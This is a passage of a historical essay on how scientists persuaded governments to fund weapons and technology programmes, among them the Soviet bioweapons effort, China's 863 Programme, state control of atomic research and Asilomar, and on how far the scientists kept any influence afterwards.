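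Ovchinnikov is supposed to have said that nobody on the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, that he had no personal interest in germ weapons. They thought he wanted political power and money for the researchers he favoured.

The evidence for all this is thin. The Soviet documents are still secret, and Zilinskas leaves open whether the remark about drugs is genuine. The memorandum is known only through Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. He had not read it but had heard about it from friends in the Academy. They told him that Ovchinnikov had copied the approach of a physicist who wrote to Stalin in 1938 to ask for nuclear weapons. That date cannot be right, because Hahn and Strassmann did not split the uranium nucleus until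 that December, so the story had changed as it was passed on. The friends may have been thinking of Flyorov's letter of 1942.

Other witnesses support the outline. Almost all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate, though none of them had the clearance to know how the leadership decided. The current head of Ovchinnikov's old institute, who admires him, also credits him with convincing the country's leaders, but says that the subject was "biosecurity". Defectors and admirers had opposite reasons to distort the story, so their agreement makes it fairly likely that he pressed the case and that leaders listened. It is much less certain that he was decisive.

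He could not have done it alone, because Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, left military decisions largely to the Ministry of Defence. General Yefim Smirnov had run the existing germ-weapons programme since the 1950s. In the late 1960s some of his colleagues thought it useless because the country had so many nuclear weapons. Genetic engineering gave Smirnov a reason to keep it. Zilinskas thinks the two men argued that the Americans would use the new technique for weapons, and that Smirnov claimed the Americans had only moved their own programme into companies and universities.

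President Nixon had ended the American programme in November 1969, but American agencies had helped to make the claim believable. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how the FBI and the US Army kept sending messages through a double agent saying that the United States was secretly continuing the programme. Nobody had told the White House, and the deception stopped only in mid-1971. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the Soviet decision. In 1970 a US Army journal also ran a lead article on "ethnic weapons", which would exploit inherited differences between populations. Soviet officers tended to read such articles as official policy because similar articles in the Soviet Union usually were.

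Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. In April 1974 the government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that reported to the military and did much of the research. By Leitenberg's count, the whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities, including the military plant at Sverdlovsk that released anthrax spores in 1979. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

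Smirnov led the new military directorate that ran the programme until he retired in 1985. Ovchinnikov benefited less directly. The government chose his institute as one of five in the Academy to carry out the secret work, he became a candidate member of the Central Committee, and a 1974 decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. If he only wanted money for biology, he got it, but it came with the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

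### Four weapons scientists write to Deng

In February 1986 the radio engineer Chen Fangyun visited the optical physicist Wang Daheng at his flat in Beijing, and according to Kankan News they talked through the night. Both had worked on the programme that built China's first nuclear bombs, missiles and satellite. They agreed that the country needed a plan for advanced technology, and Wang Daheng drafted a letter that the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang and the satellite engineer Yang Jiachi also signed.

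The United States had begun the Strategic Defense Initiative, and Europe and Japan had announced technology programmes of their own. According to *863计划* (刘, 2019), the scientists argued that China could not buy the most important technology abroad and might never recover if it started late. It should follow foreign advances with whatever money and people it could spare, rather than wait ten or fifteen years to become richer. They also urged the government to use the experts it already had, many of whom had spent their careers on weapons. *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (RealClearWorld, 2009) describes the letter mainly as a warning that decades of military research had crippled civilian science.

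The scientists finished the letter on 3 March. According to *王大珩* (尹 2023), a Chinese profile of Wang Daheng, it reached Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, by the "back door", through Wang's assistant Zhang Hong, who was married to one of Deng's daughters. On 5 March Deng wrote on the letter that the proposal was very important and that officials should decide quickly.

His note set off a review that lasted more than half a year. The State Council, China's cabinet, held seven meetings and consulted over 200 experts before the government issued an outline on 18 November. The plan became known as the 863 Programme, after the year and month of the letter. It covered fifteen themes across biotechnology, space, information technology, advanced defence, automation, energy and new materials, and the government added marine technology in 1996. According to Xinmin Weekly (2019), Deng's rule was to combine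 military and civilian work but put civilian needs first, and biologists were surprised to see their field listed first.

When asked how much the scientists needed, Wang Ganchang hesitated and suggested 200 million yuan a year. The government approved 10 billion, which Chinese accounts compare with total state spending of about 200 billion yuan that year. The comparison exaggerates the programme's size, because the 10 billion was meant to last about fifteen years. That is roughly 670 million a year, or a third of one per cent of the 1986 budget. In CERNET's *High-tech sector to get cash injection* (2001), a science ministry official says that the state had put in only 5.7 billion yuan over fifteen years, or about 380 million a year. This is less than twice what Wang had asked for, before allowing for the high inflation of the period.

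None of the four scientists who proposed the programme took charge of it. The government gave overall responsibility to Zhu Guangya, another veteran of the bomb programme, and groups of scientists from different institutes managed the separate fields. China's Ministry of Science and Technology calls this an "expert responsibility system" in *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*. The four scientists' profession benefited, and Feigenbaum (1999), in *Who's Behind China's High-Technology 'Revolution'*, credits the country's "bomb makers" with remaking its technology policy. Their own fields benefited too. The programme funded work on powerful lasers, and its space studies led to the 1992 decision to send people into orbit.

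### Why leaders agreed so quickly

Roosevelt took two years, and needed a plan with cost estimates, before he committed to a large uranium programme. Deng approved the 863 idea in two days, and Nehru set up the commission in less than four months. They moved faster partly because the requests were easier to grant. Bhabha wanted three people and an office, and the Chinese scientists wanted a sum that their leader could afford several times over.

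It also helped that the scientists needed only one person's approval. Nehru, Bhutto and Deng could each start a programme more or less on their own authority. In Moscow, according to Zilinskas, officials who learned that Brezhnev favoured something would tell each other that "there is an opinion" and carry it out without argument. Three of the advocates could reach the leader through office, friendship or a son-in-law. Khan had no such connection, but Bhutto listened to him because nobody else could offer inside knowledge of a European enrichment plant.

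All of the advocates could point to a country that really was ahead. Someone abroad had often shown that the technology worked, so a leader, unlike Roosevelt in 1941, did not have to take the science on trust. That may be why accounts of these requests do not include figures like those in the MAUD report. The argument that a country is behind is also hard to disprove. Evidence eventually showed that Germany had no bomb programme, but a country that catches up in one field will still be behind in others. The 863 Programme, which was proposed on this argument, lasted thirty years.

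Private owners did not obstruct these programmes. The Tatas had paid for Bhabha's institute but had no nuclear business to lose, and in the Soviet Union and China research already belonged to the state. Any opposition came from inside government, from generals who thought germ weapons useless or rivals who wanted the same budget.

### What a career interest does to advice

A scientist who stands to gain from a programme can still be right about it. Khan's centrifuges worked, and China did lag in lasers and biotechnology. The people who understand a new technology usually want to work on it, so a government that wanted only disinterested experts would often find none. Advocates who expect to run a programme also have some reason not to promise the impossible, since they would be responsible if it failed. Teller did not have that incentive when he wrote his letters about the X-ray laser, because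 he did not have to build it.

The scientists' interest in the programme seems to do more damage to their choice of argument. If the accounts are right, Ovchinnikov knew that leaders paid for weapons, so he described his science as a weapon. The leaders then built the weapons, and the work went on until at least 1992. An adviser who exaggerates a military use to get research money cannot count on the state to recognise the exaggeration.

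Putting a programme's advocate in charge of it also affects who can check his advice. Bhabha asked for a body that reported directly to the prime minister, and Khan obtained a laboratory outside Pakistan's atomic energy commission, which might have judged its work. Both had respectable reasons, since secrecy and speed matter in such work. As a result, Nehru and Zia each relied for progress reports on a man whose position depended on that progress.

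China's review is the best counter-example, though only a partial one. The government sent the letter to 200 other scientists before spending anything, and it put someone else in charge. *“两弹一星”和工程科技的创新发展* (杜 2019), by the physicist who led the laser group, quotes Wang Daheng as recalling that some people doubted whether the laser project should continue, and that it survived a later nationwide review. But many of the reviewers must have come from the institutes that would receive the money, so they were better placed to judge which projects deserved support than whether the whole programme did.

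An official who can't judge the science can still check an advocate's claims about other countries, because the advocate has no special knowledge of them. The Soviet leadership had a chance to do this in August 1972, when the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American germ-weapons laboratories that the US government was converting to cancer research. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. By then the leadership had approved the expansion, and neither Ovchinnikov nor Smirnov had any reason to ask for a second look.

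## How the state took control, and how much say the scientists kept

Bhabha and Khan ran the programmes they had asked for, but the physicists who pressed Britain and the United States for an atomic bomb did not run theirs. By the end of 1942 most of them answered to administrators and Army officers. In July 1945 seventy of them signed a petition that did not reach the president before he used the bomb.

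Washington took control through contracts, security clearances, limits on who could know what, Army command and patent agreements, without seizing university laboratories. Scientists accepted nearly all of this because of the war and because each step seemed small.

### Contracts, compartments and command

Vannevar Bush set up most of the system of state control by going around the existing authorities. In 1940 he won Roosevelt's approval for the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) in a meeting that lasted less than ten minutes. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) quotes Bush's memoirs, in which he agrees with critics who called this an "end run" by a small group that wanted the money and authority for new weapons. The committee then funded universities and companies by contract, so Washington chose which work to pay for.

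Once Bush had his own organisation, he did not let others go around it. In early 1941 a scientist in England urged Conant to speed up fission research, and Conant ended the conversation because the complaint was "out of channels". When Ernest Lawrence also pushed for faster work, Bush told him that he was "running the show" and that Lawrence could work through the committee or stay "utterly on the outside". Palladium's article defends Bush, arguing that he had to find the few real breakthroughs among many proposals, all supposedly vital to the war. That is fair, but his rule also left physicists with no accepted way to take a question to anyone above him.

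In October 1941, Roosevelt limited discussion of nuclear policy to six people, none of them a working physicist. The scientists therefore had no formal say over the use of the bomb, even before anyone knew whether it would work.

The Army's takeover in 1942 brought military security. Nobody could work on the project without a clearance, and Groves wanted each person to know only what the job required. Such compartments limit what a spy can steal, though they did not stop Klaus Fuchs. They also weakened the scientists in arguments about policy. A reactor designer in Chicago knew little about the war with Japan or the government's plans, so officials could always answer criticism by saying the critic lacked the facts.

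The scientists had the most bargaining power before they joined. The original plan for Los Alamos was to make its scientists Army officers, and Oppenheimer was willing to become one. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists he wanted to recruit, refused to work under military discipline. Groves gave way, and the University of California ran the laboratory under contract. Oppenheimer also won permission for regular meetings where scientists could discuss problems from across the laboratory.

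Szilard worked on reactors at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and objected to the compartmentalization of information throughout the war. Groves put him under surveillance and considered imprisoning him. In 1939, Szilard had done more than anyone to persuade physicists to keep fission quiet. According to *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he said after the war that the project's most powerful weapon was the "SECRET" stamp.

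Patents might have given a few inventors some influence after the war, since whoever owned the rights to the first reactor could have bargained over nuclear power. Szilard and Fermi had designed it together, but Szilard signed his rights over to the government in 1943 for about $15,000. When the Patent Office issued the reactor patent in 1955, it named the two men as inventors and the United States as owner.

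### ICI and Eldorado

The chemical company ICI had helped the MAUD committee estimate the cost of a separation plant, and in 1941 it offered to take over the work on uranium as a source of power. The papers in Wellcome Collection's *MAUD Committee* cover ICI's negotiations that year with Hans Halban, a member of the Paris fission group who had escaped to England with most of the world's heavy water. Some ministers supported having ICI run the bomb work too.

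The government's scientific advisers objected to leaving such a technology in private hands, and the government kept control of it. In autumn 1941 it set up a directorate inside the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, under the deliberately meaningless name Tube Alloys, and made a cabinet minister, Sir John Anderson, responsible for it. ICI lent Wallace Akers to direct the project but did not get ownership of it.

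Even this limited role led American officials to suspect that Akers wanted their results for ICI's post-war business. The suspicion helped to cut British scientists off from much of the American work in early 1943. That August, Churchill tried to restore the exchange of information by signing the Quebec Agreement, which gave the United States a veto over Britain's industrial use of atomic energy after the war.

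Canada carried out the clearest nationalization in the record, because it took a working private company from shareholders who had not offered to sell. In 1930 the prospector Gilbert LaBine found pitchblende, an ore that contains radium and uranium, at Great Bear Lake in the far north. His company, Eldorado, mined it for radium until 1940 and treated the uranium as a by-product. In 1942 it won a contract to supply the Manhattan Project, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's First Uranium Mine*.

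The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Eldorado Gold Mines Limited* says that the Canadian government secretly bought the company before nationalizing it. The purchase can't have covered every share, because there were still private shareholders to pay off in 1944. From September 1943, all new discoveries of radioactive minerals belonged to the state and private prospectors could no longer claim them, according to CIM Magazine's *The rush for Saskatchewan's uranium*. A cabinet order of 27 January 1944 then took over all of Eldorado's shares.

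The government paid $1.35 a share, or a little more than $5 million in total. Officials told shareholders who complained not to ask questions, according to TIME's *Radium City*, and only after Hiroshima did the government explain that it had needed "to guarantee a Government supply". *The Development of the Canadian Uranium Industry* (1962) notes that the directors had agreed that the price was fair. Their agreement is weak evidence, because TIME also reports that LaBine and his associates stayed on as employees. The total was about eighteen times the company's 1942 profit of $280,000, which looks generous for a small radium mine, but the shareholders could not know that bomb-makers now wanted their ore, because the government was keeping that secret.

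The government had motives besides supply. TIME's *Suspicions* later reported that officials had been unhappy with how the company operated and that the government was investigating it. In 1947 the government replaced the LaBines with its own choice of president, W. J. Bennett, who made Eldorado a very profitable supplier to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

The Canadian state kept only part of the uranium industry. The ban on private claims apparently ended in December 1947. Private mines multiplied in the 1950s, although they had to sell through Eldorado. By 1961 pressure from the mining industry had forced Eldorado to stop prospecting.

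### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Groves's authority came from the war, so Congress had to decide who would run the American plants in peacetime. The War Department drafted a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. Bush, Conant and Groves testified at the hearings, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter asking Congress to pass the bill quickly.

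Many younger scientists rebelled, fearing that the bill would put even academic nuclear research under military secrecy. *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024), by the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, describes how they formed groups at Chicago, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and the radar laboratory in Massachusetts. Within a month they had opened a volunteer-staffed Washington office and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet people who had worked on the bomb, and by the end of the year the bill had stalled. Brien McMahon, the senator who later campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, put forward a rival bill that gave control to a civilian commission. Palladium reports that an irate Groves guessed that Szilard had written it. Truman signed a much-amended version of McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946.

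The text that Atomic Archive reproduces shows that the law kept most of the wartime methods of control and made them permanent.

| Wartime method | What the 1946 law provided |
|---|---|
| Contracts | Companies could run plants for the government but not own them, and had to accept frequent inspections and security rules |
| Clearances | The FBI investigated the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who needed secret data |
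| Compartments | All data on making weapons or fissionable material were secret unless the commission released them |
| Army command | Five civilian commissioners, whom the president appointed, ran the programme; a military committee could appeal against their decisions |
| Patents signed over | Nobody could patent an invention useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material; the state cancelled existing patents and paid compensation |

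The commission owned all fissionable material, whoever had made it, and private laboratories could only borrow it, in amounts too small for a bomb. Private owners could keep research equipment if it could not produce enough material for a weapon in a reasonable time.

The secrecy rules went further than wartime practice. Normally a document becomes secret only when an official decides it is, but the law's new category, "restricted data", was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States was death. McMahon's original bill called for releasing information "with the utmost liberality", but the final version replaced that section with one titled "Control of Information". The news in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada probably explains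 much of the change.

The campaigners won civilian control of the government's legal monopoly, but they did not cause the monopoly itself. The War Department's bill would also have kept the field in government hands, and few people in Congress wanted private owners for bomb material. Civilian control was incomplete. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the armed forces had custody of nearly every American nuclear weapon from the Eisenhower administration onward, although they still needed the president's authority to use one.

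The law also stopped the United States from sharing atomic information with Britain and Canada. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that both countries had contributed technology and people to the project. Within months, the British government decided to build its own bomb.

American companies regained part of the field eight years later. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954) let them own reactors under new construction permits and operating licences, which the government could change or revoke. The government still owned the fuel for another ten years, and the rules on restricted data remained.

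### Trying to influence how the bomb was used

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had explained much of how fission works, had better access to the leaders of the wartime alliance than any other scientist. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, visited Los Alamos, and began to worry about what would happen once the Soviet Union also had a bomb. *The atomic bomb* (2017) describes his view that nobody could suppress the knowledge for long. He wanted the Allies to tell the Soviets about the project before using the weapon and to work towards an enforceable agreement against its spread.

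Churchill rejected Bohr's idea when they met in 1944. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed with it and expected Churchill to come round. A month later the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and secretly agreed to keep the project hidden, continue it after the war, and put Bohr under surveillance. Churchill told his science adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

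Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Bohr's plan had little downside in hindsight, because Soviet spies were already sending the secrets to Moscow. Roosevelt did not know how much they had obtained, and it is unclear whether Stalin would have accepted a bargain. Bohr did about as much as an outside adviser could, meeting both Churchill and Roosevelt and winning Roosevelt over, but a month later Roosevelt signed an agreement that did the opposite of what Bohr had proposed.

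Joseph Rotblat left instead of arguing. He was a Polish physicist who had helped start the British programme because he feared a German bomb, and he moved to Los Alamos when it merged with the American one. In 1944, after American intelligence had concluded that there was no serious German project, he heard Groves say at dinner, as he recalled it, that the purpose was now to "subdue" the Soviet Union. He left at the end of the year. By his later account, security officers had a file accusing him of planning to spy, and he agreed to tell colleagues that he was going home for family reasons. So nobody at Los Alamos heard his argument, and his departure had no visible effect on the programme.

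In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum arguing that the bomb would matter far more after the war than during it. Einstein wrote a letter to help him see Roosevelt, expressing "much confidence in Szilard's judgement" (quoted in CERN Courier). Szilard also arranged to see Eleanor Roosevelt, but the president died before the meeting. He then found people in Kansas City who knew Truman, and the White House sent him to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state.

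Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey visited Byrnes in South Carolina in May. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan and proposed that a group of scientists advise the cabinet directly. Byrnes recalled that Szilard complained of not knowing enough about government policy, and that his "desire to participate in policymaking" made a bad impression. Szilard was in a weak position because the project's compartmentalization limited what he knew, and Byrnes thought him presumptuous for wanting to know more. By Szilard's account, Byrnes said the project had cost two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money.

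### The Franck Report and the petition

The most carefully argued protest came from the Chicago laboratory. Its director, Arthur Compton, let the physicist James Franck lead a small committee on the bomb's social and political implications. Franck had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the committee's report of June 1945, which Szilard also signed. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable, and called for the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the new United Nations first. Compton forwarded the report to Stimson but objected in his covering letter that holding the bomb back might prolong the war and lead to more deaths.

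The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, asked Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton whether any demonstration could end the war. They replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Von Hippel thinks the committee asked the wrong question, because it left out what the Soviet Union would conclude from a secret decision to bomb Japan without warning. That criticism is fair, since the arms race was the Franck committee's main point, but the four scientists could have raised the issue themselves. Some scientists did have a say over the use of the bomb, and they advised what officials already intended to do.

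The report did influence later thinking. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the political scientist Robert Gilpin later traced a "control" school of thought about nuclear weapons back to it.

Szilard's petition followed on 17 July, the day after the first atomic test. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, quotes its warning that the United States might be "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". The signatories asked Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and to consider the danger of an arms race before deciding. On 26 July Truman warned Japan to surrender, but he did not mention a new kind of weapon.

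The petition is usually said to have had about 70 signatures, but *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* gives 155, probably by adding similar petitions from Oak Ridge. Ord writes that the petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, while *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* says that the Army delayed it. The Army is more likely to have stopped it, because it classified the petition as secret after the war and did not release it until 1961. Ord adds that the petition encouraged Groves to fire many of the signatories. The scientists had followed an official route controlled by the person they were complaining about.

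### The Baruch Plan and Oppenheimer's clearance

After the war the scientists' idea of international control briefly became American policy. Oppenheimer was the main technical author of a March 1946 government report proposing that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. At Truman's request, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted those bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The UN commission approved Baruch's version at the end of December, but the Soviet Union abstained, and the plan went no further.

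*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that better procedures and better-informed officials would probably not have saved the plan, given the politics of the time. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, and accepting the plan would have meant stopping short of a bomb while the Americans kept theirs. Officials who, like Groves, expected the American monopoly to last also had little reason to offer better terms. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, however, most experts in 1945 expected it to last only four or five years.

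Oppenheimer kept his access longer than any of the other critics, but an administrative decision was enough to end it. In December 1953 the AEC suspended his clearance. Its chairman was now Lewis Strauss, who had made the first formal proposal for a crash programme on the hydrogen bomb. The charges covered Oppenheimer's pre-war Communist friends and relatives and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At a closed hearing in spring 1954, Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance.

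The commissioners then also voted, four to one, against restoring Oppenheimer's security clearance, one day before his consulting contract was due to expire. They cited defects of character and his associations, two of the three grounds that the 1946 law required the FBI to investigate. The civilian commission that the atomic scientists had campaigned for used its powers against the most famous of them. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death.

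### Does access give scientists control?

In a report on Szilard, Bohr and their colleagues, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded from these defeats that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders are not enough. They argued that anyone who wants to affect decisions reliably has to be the person who makes them. The Palladium article, which comes from the same research, contrasts Szilard with Bush, who understood Washington, had people who could staff an organisation, and left the use of weapons to the president and the generals. Szilard wanted to guide the bomb's use as well as its development. He had dreamed since the 1920s of an order of exceptional people who would guide society, but he never organised even his own colleagues well.

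Szilard's manner was part of the problem. Bernstein (1987) describes how his provocations and unsolicited advice annoyed officers and science administrators. But personality can't explain the whole pattern, because Bohr was tactful and highly respected, and Churchill wanted to lock him up. Even Bush, a government insider, failed to persuade Truman to adopt the international collaboration he recommended in September 1945.

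Haydn Belfield broadly shares Burja and Lerangis's view of the Manhattan Project, but objects that one case can't support so general a rule. He points to the scientists and officials who worked for arms control around 1970, among them the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who pressed for an end to the American biological weapons programme. The rule also treats scientists as one party, although eminent scientists stood on both sides of nearly every dispute, from the demonstration to the May–Johnson bill and the hydrogen bomb. When scientists disagreed, officials could take the advice they preferred. This is a weaker claim than that officials ignored scientists, but it is no more encouraging for a scientist who wants to restrain a government.

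Later successes are a better test of scientists' influence. In 1957 Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist, started an appeal against nuclear tests that 11,000 scientists signed. In 1961 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told Nikita Khrushchev that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all but underground tests in 1963, soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. Scientists had made the case for a ban and raised public alarm about fallout, but the timing suggests that the crisis mattered more than their advocacy.

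Scientists have a stronger claim to have influenced missile defence. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson decided to deploy a system of nuclear-armed interceptors, although his science advisers had opposed it. The Army planned to put most of the interceptors near large cities. Residents objected, and physicists from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago supplied them with facts and speakers. In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could fool the system with decoys. The government cancelled it in March 1969. A replacement survived in the Senate only by the vice president's casting vote, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to token defences. After failing to persuade the government as advisers, scientists achieved much of what they wanted by campaigning in public, with help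 from angry suburban residents and a divided Senate.

In the 1980s a few physicists found a way to settle a dispute that diplomats had failed to resolve. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree on how to measure the explosions. The Americans wanted to put a cable in a shaft beside the bomb, and the Soviets wanted to use distant earthquake sensors. Von Hippel, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov and others proposed that each country host a test, with teams from both sides using both methods. The governments ran the experiment in 1988, the sensors proved accurate, and the two countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

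Gronlund credits a few scientists with that result. She and von Hippel both campaigned for arms control, so they may be generous to their own side, but this claim is convincing because the dispute was technical and both governments wanted to settle it. By contrast, when scientists lost in 1944 and 1945, a handful of people were making the decisions in secret, the scientists could not appeal to the public, and the leaders already knew what they wanted. The campaign for civilian control, only months after Hiroshima, involved some of the same scientists and succeeded because Congress was deciding and the newspapers were interested.

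Szilard changed his methods late in life. In 1961 he asked members of the National Academy of Sciences to sign a petition condemning President John F. Kennedy's policies after the failed invasion of Cuba. Only a sixth signed, and Franck told him that scientists were too ready to take their scientific reputations as proof of political judgement. Szilard gave up petitions and in 1962 founded the Council for a Livable World, which raised money for Senate candidates who supported arms control. He reasoned that because every state elects two senators, votes would cost least in the states with the fewest people. The council's first successful candidate was George McGovern of South Dakota.

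## Technologies the state did not take over, and how often it does

Most scientists known for approaching a government are known because something came of it. Other approaches ended in a polite refusal, a set of laboratory rules or a threatening letter. Anyone who counts only the famous cases will greatly overestimate how often such approaches lead to a takeover.

### A patent for the Admiralty's files

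Szilard's 1934 patent on a neutron chain reaction described a process that nobody could have carried out. In his main example, carbon absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and releases a single neutron, which beryllium absorbs to release another pair, and the cycle repeats. Each reaction sets off only one more, so the chain would produce heat without multiplying, as an explosion requires. No one had ever observed a bound pair of neutrons. An early version named uranium and thorium as elements that might sustain a chain, but Szilard removed that passage.

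The War Office let Szilard explain his ideas to its radiological research director at Woolwich in September 1935, but wrote on 8 October that it saw "no reason to keep the specification secret". The Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The archive also calls Szilard the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb, which overstates the patent, since the specification describes a source of heat and power. Ornaverum's *World Set Free* quotes his later explanation that he had read H. G. Wells and "did not want this patent to become public". MIRI's summary counts secrecy among the patent's failures, but if secrecy was Szilard's only aim, he achieved it, because the specification was not published until 1949.

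The Admiralty did nothing else with it. Szilard went on testing elements on his own until experiments on indium in 1938 convinced him that the idea was dead. According to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to the Admiralty that December to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. When he heard about fission in January, he sent a telegram to reinstate the patent. In July 1949 the Ministry of Supply, which ran Britain's nuclear programme, told him it thought the patent was legally invalid and of no interest to the government.

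The Admiralty kept Szilard's patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret, which cost it almost nothing. It never paid for any research because Szilard had not identified a material that would make the reaction work, so there was no device to build.

### Biologists who asked for rules

By the early 1970s molecular biologists could cut DNA with enzymes, splice together pieces from different organisms and put the result into bacteria. They hoped to use the technique, called recombinant DNA, to make cheap insulin and learn much more basic biology. But the usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some researchers feared that a spliced strain might escape and spread cancer or antibiotic resistance.

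In June 1973 a conference of these biologists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice. A year later the academy's panel recommended that scientists postpone certain experiments, that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up a committee to write guidelines, and that an international meeting discuss the risks (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a brief for Congress). Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the panel, helped organise the meeting, which was held at Asilomar in California in February 1975. About 150 scientists attended and agreed that work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment.

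The NIH turned this into detailed rules in June 1976. Laboratories had to meet one of four levels of physical containment, the highest with airlocks and protective clothing, and riskier work had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The rules applied only to researchers with NIH money, who could lose their grants for breaking them, but other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grantees. Hardly any private laboratories were using the technique yet. Johnson says that most companies complied voluntarily, while the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes their compliance to pressure from the Food and Drug Administration and other regulators.

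Most observers expected a law to follow. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) wrote that there was near agreement on some form of federal legislation, but that its scope and strictness were undecided. A bill sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy would have gone much further than the NIH had. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a federal commission would have licensed laboratories, sent inspectors and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day. The bill would have brought private research under federal direction too, though still well short of a state-run project.

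Congress considered at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979 and passed none. Two got through committee in 1977 and 1978 but never reached the floor. The National Library of Medicine blames divisions among members, some of whom wanted penalties while others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Universities also lobbied hard. They wanted a federal law mainly to stop cities from writing their own, and The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that when an amendment weakened that protection, Harvard withdrew its support and a committee chairman asked its lobbyist to draft a replacement. The threat of strict local rules had also receded. Time's *Doomsday* describes how the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT, let it resume in February 1977 under rules only slightly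 stricter than the NIH's. By the end of that year, congressional staff were trying to get out of what Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, called a "legislative morass", and proposed a two-year stopgap, which also failed.

Meanwhile nothing had gone wrong in the laboratories. The NIH relaxed the rules in 1978 and again in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, had preferred guidelines to a law partly because he could revise them quickly, as he then did. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not regulate research that it pays for. His objection is fair, but in 1982 the NIH's committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions the agency funded.

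The mild outcome in the United States can't be explained only by recombinant DNA being cheap and already spread across many laboratories, because the Soviet government set out to develop weapons with the same technique. It created Biopreparat, the organisation that would do this work, ten months before Asilomar. Five Soviet scientists came to the meeting (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, RAND). Fredrickson wrote that they joined the consensus, and took it as proof that "a world partitioned politically could nevertheless hold an undivided scientific community". Ovchinnikov had reportedly offered his leaders a weapon, whereas Berg and his colleagues asked for caution from a government that had given up germ weapons in 1969. The NIH also already funded most of the research, so it could set rules by attaching conditions to grants.

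Vermeer treats Asilomar as a success for self-government by scientists, and most accounts agree. But it was an easy test because the feared organisms never appeared and everyone wanted to get back to work. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited despite earlier appeals for a moratorium. Other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it.

### Cryptographers who wanted to be left alone

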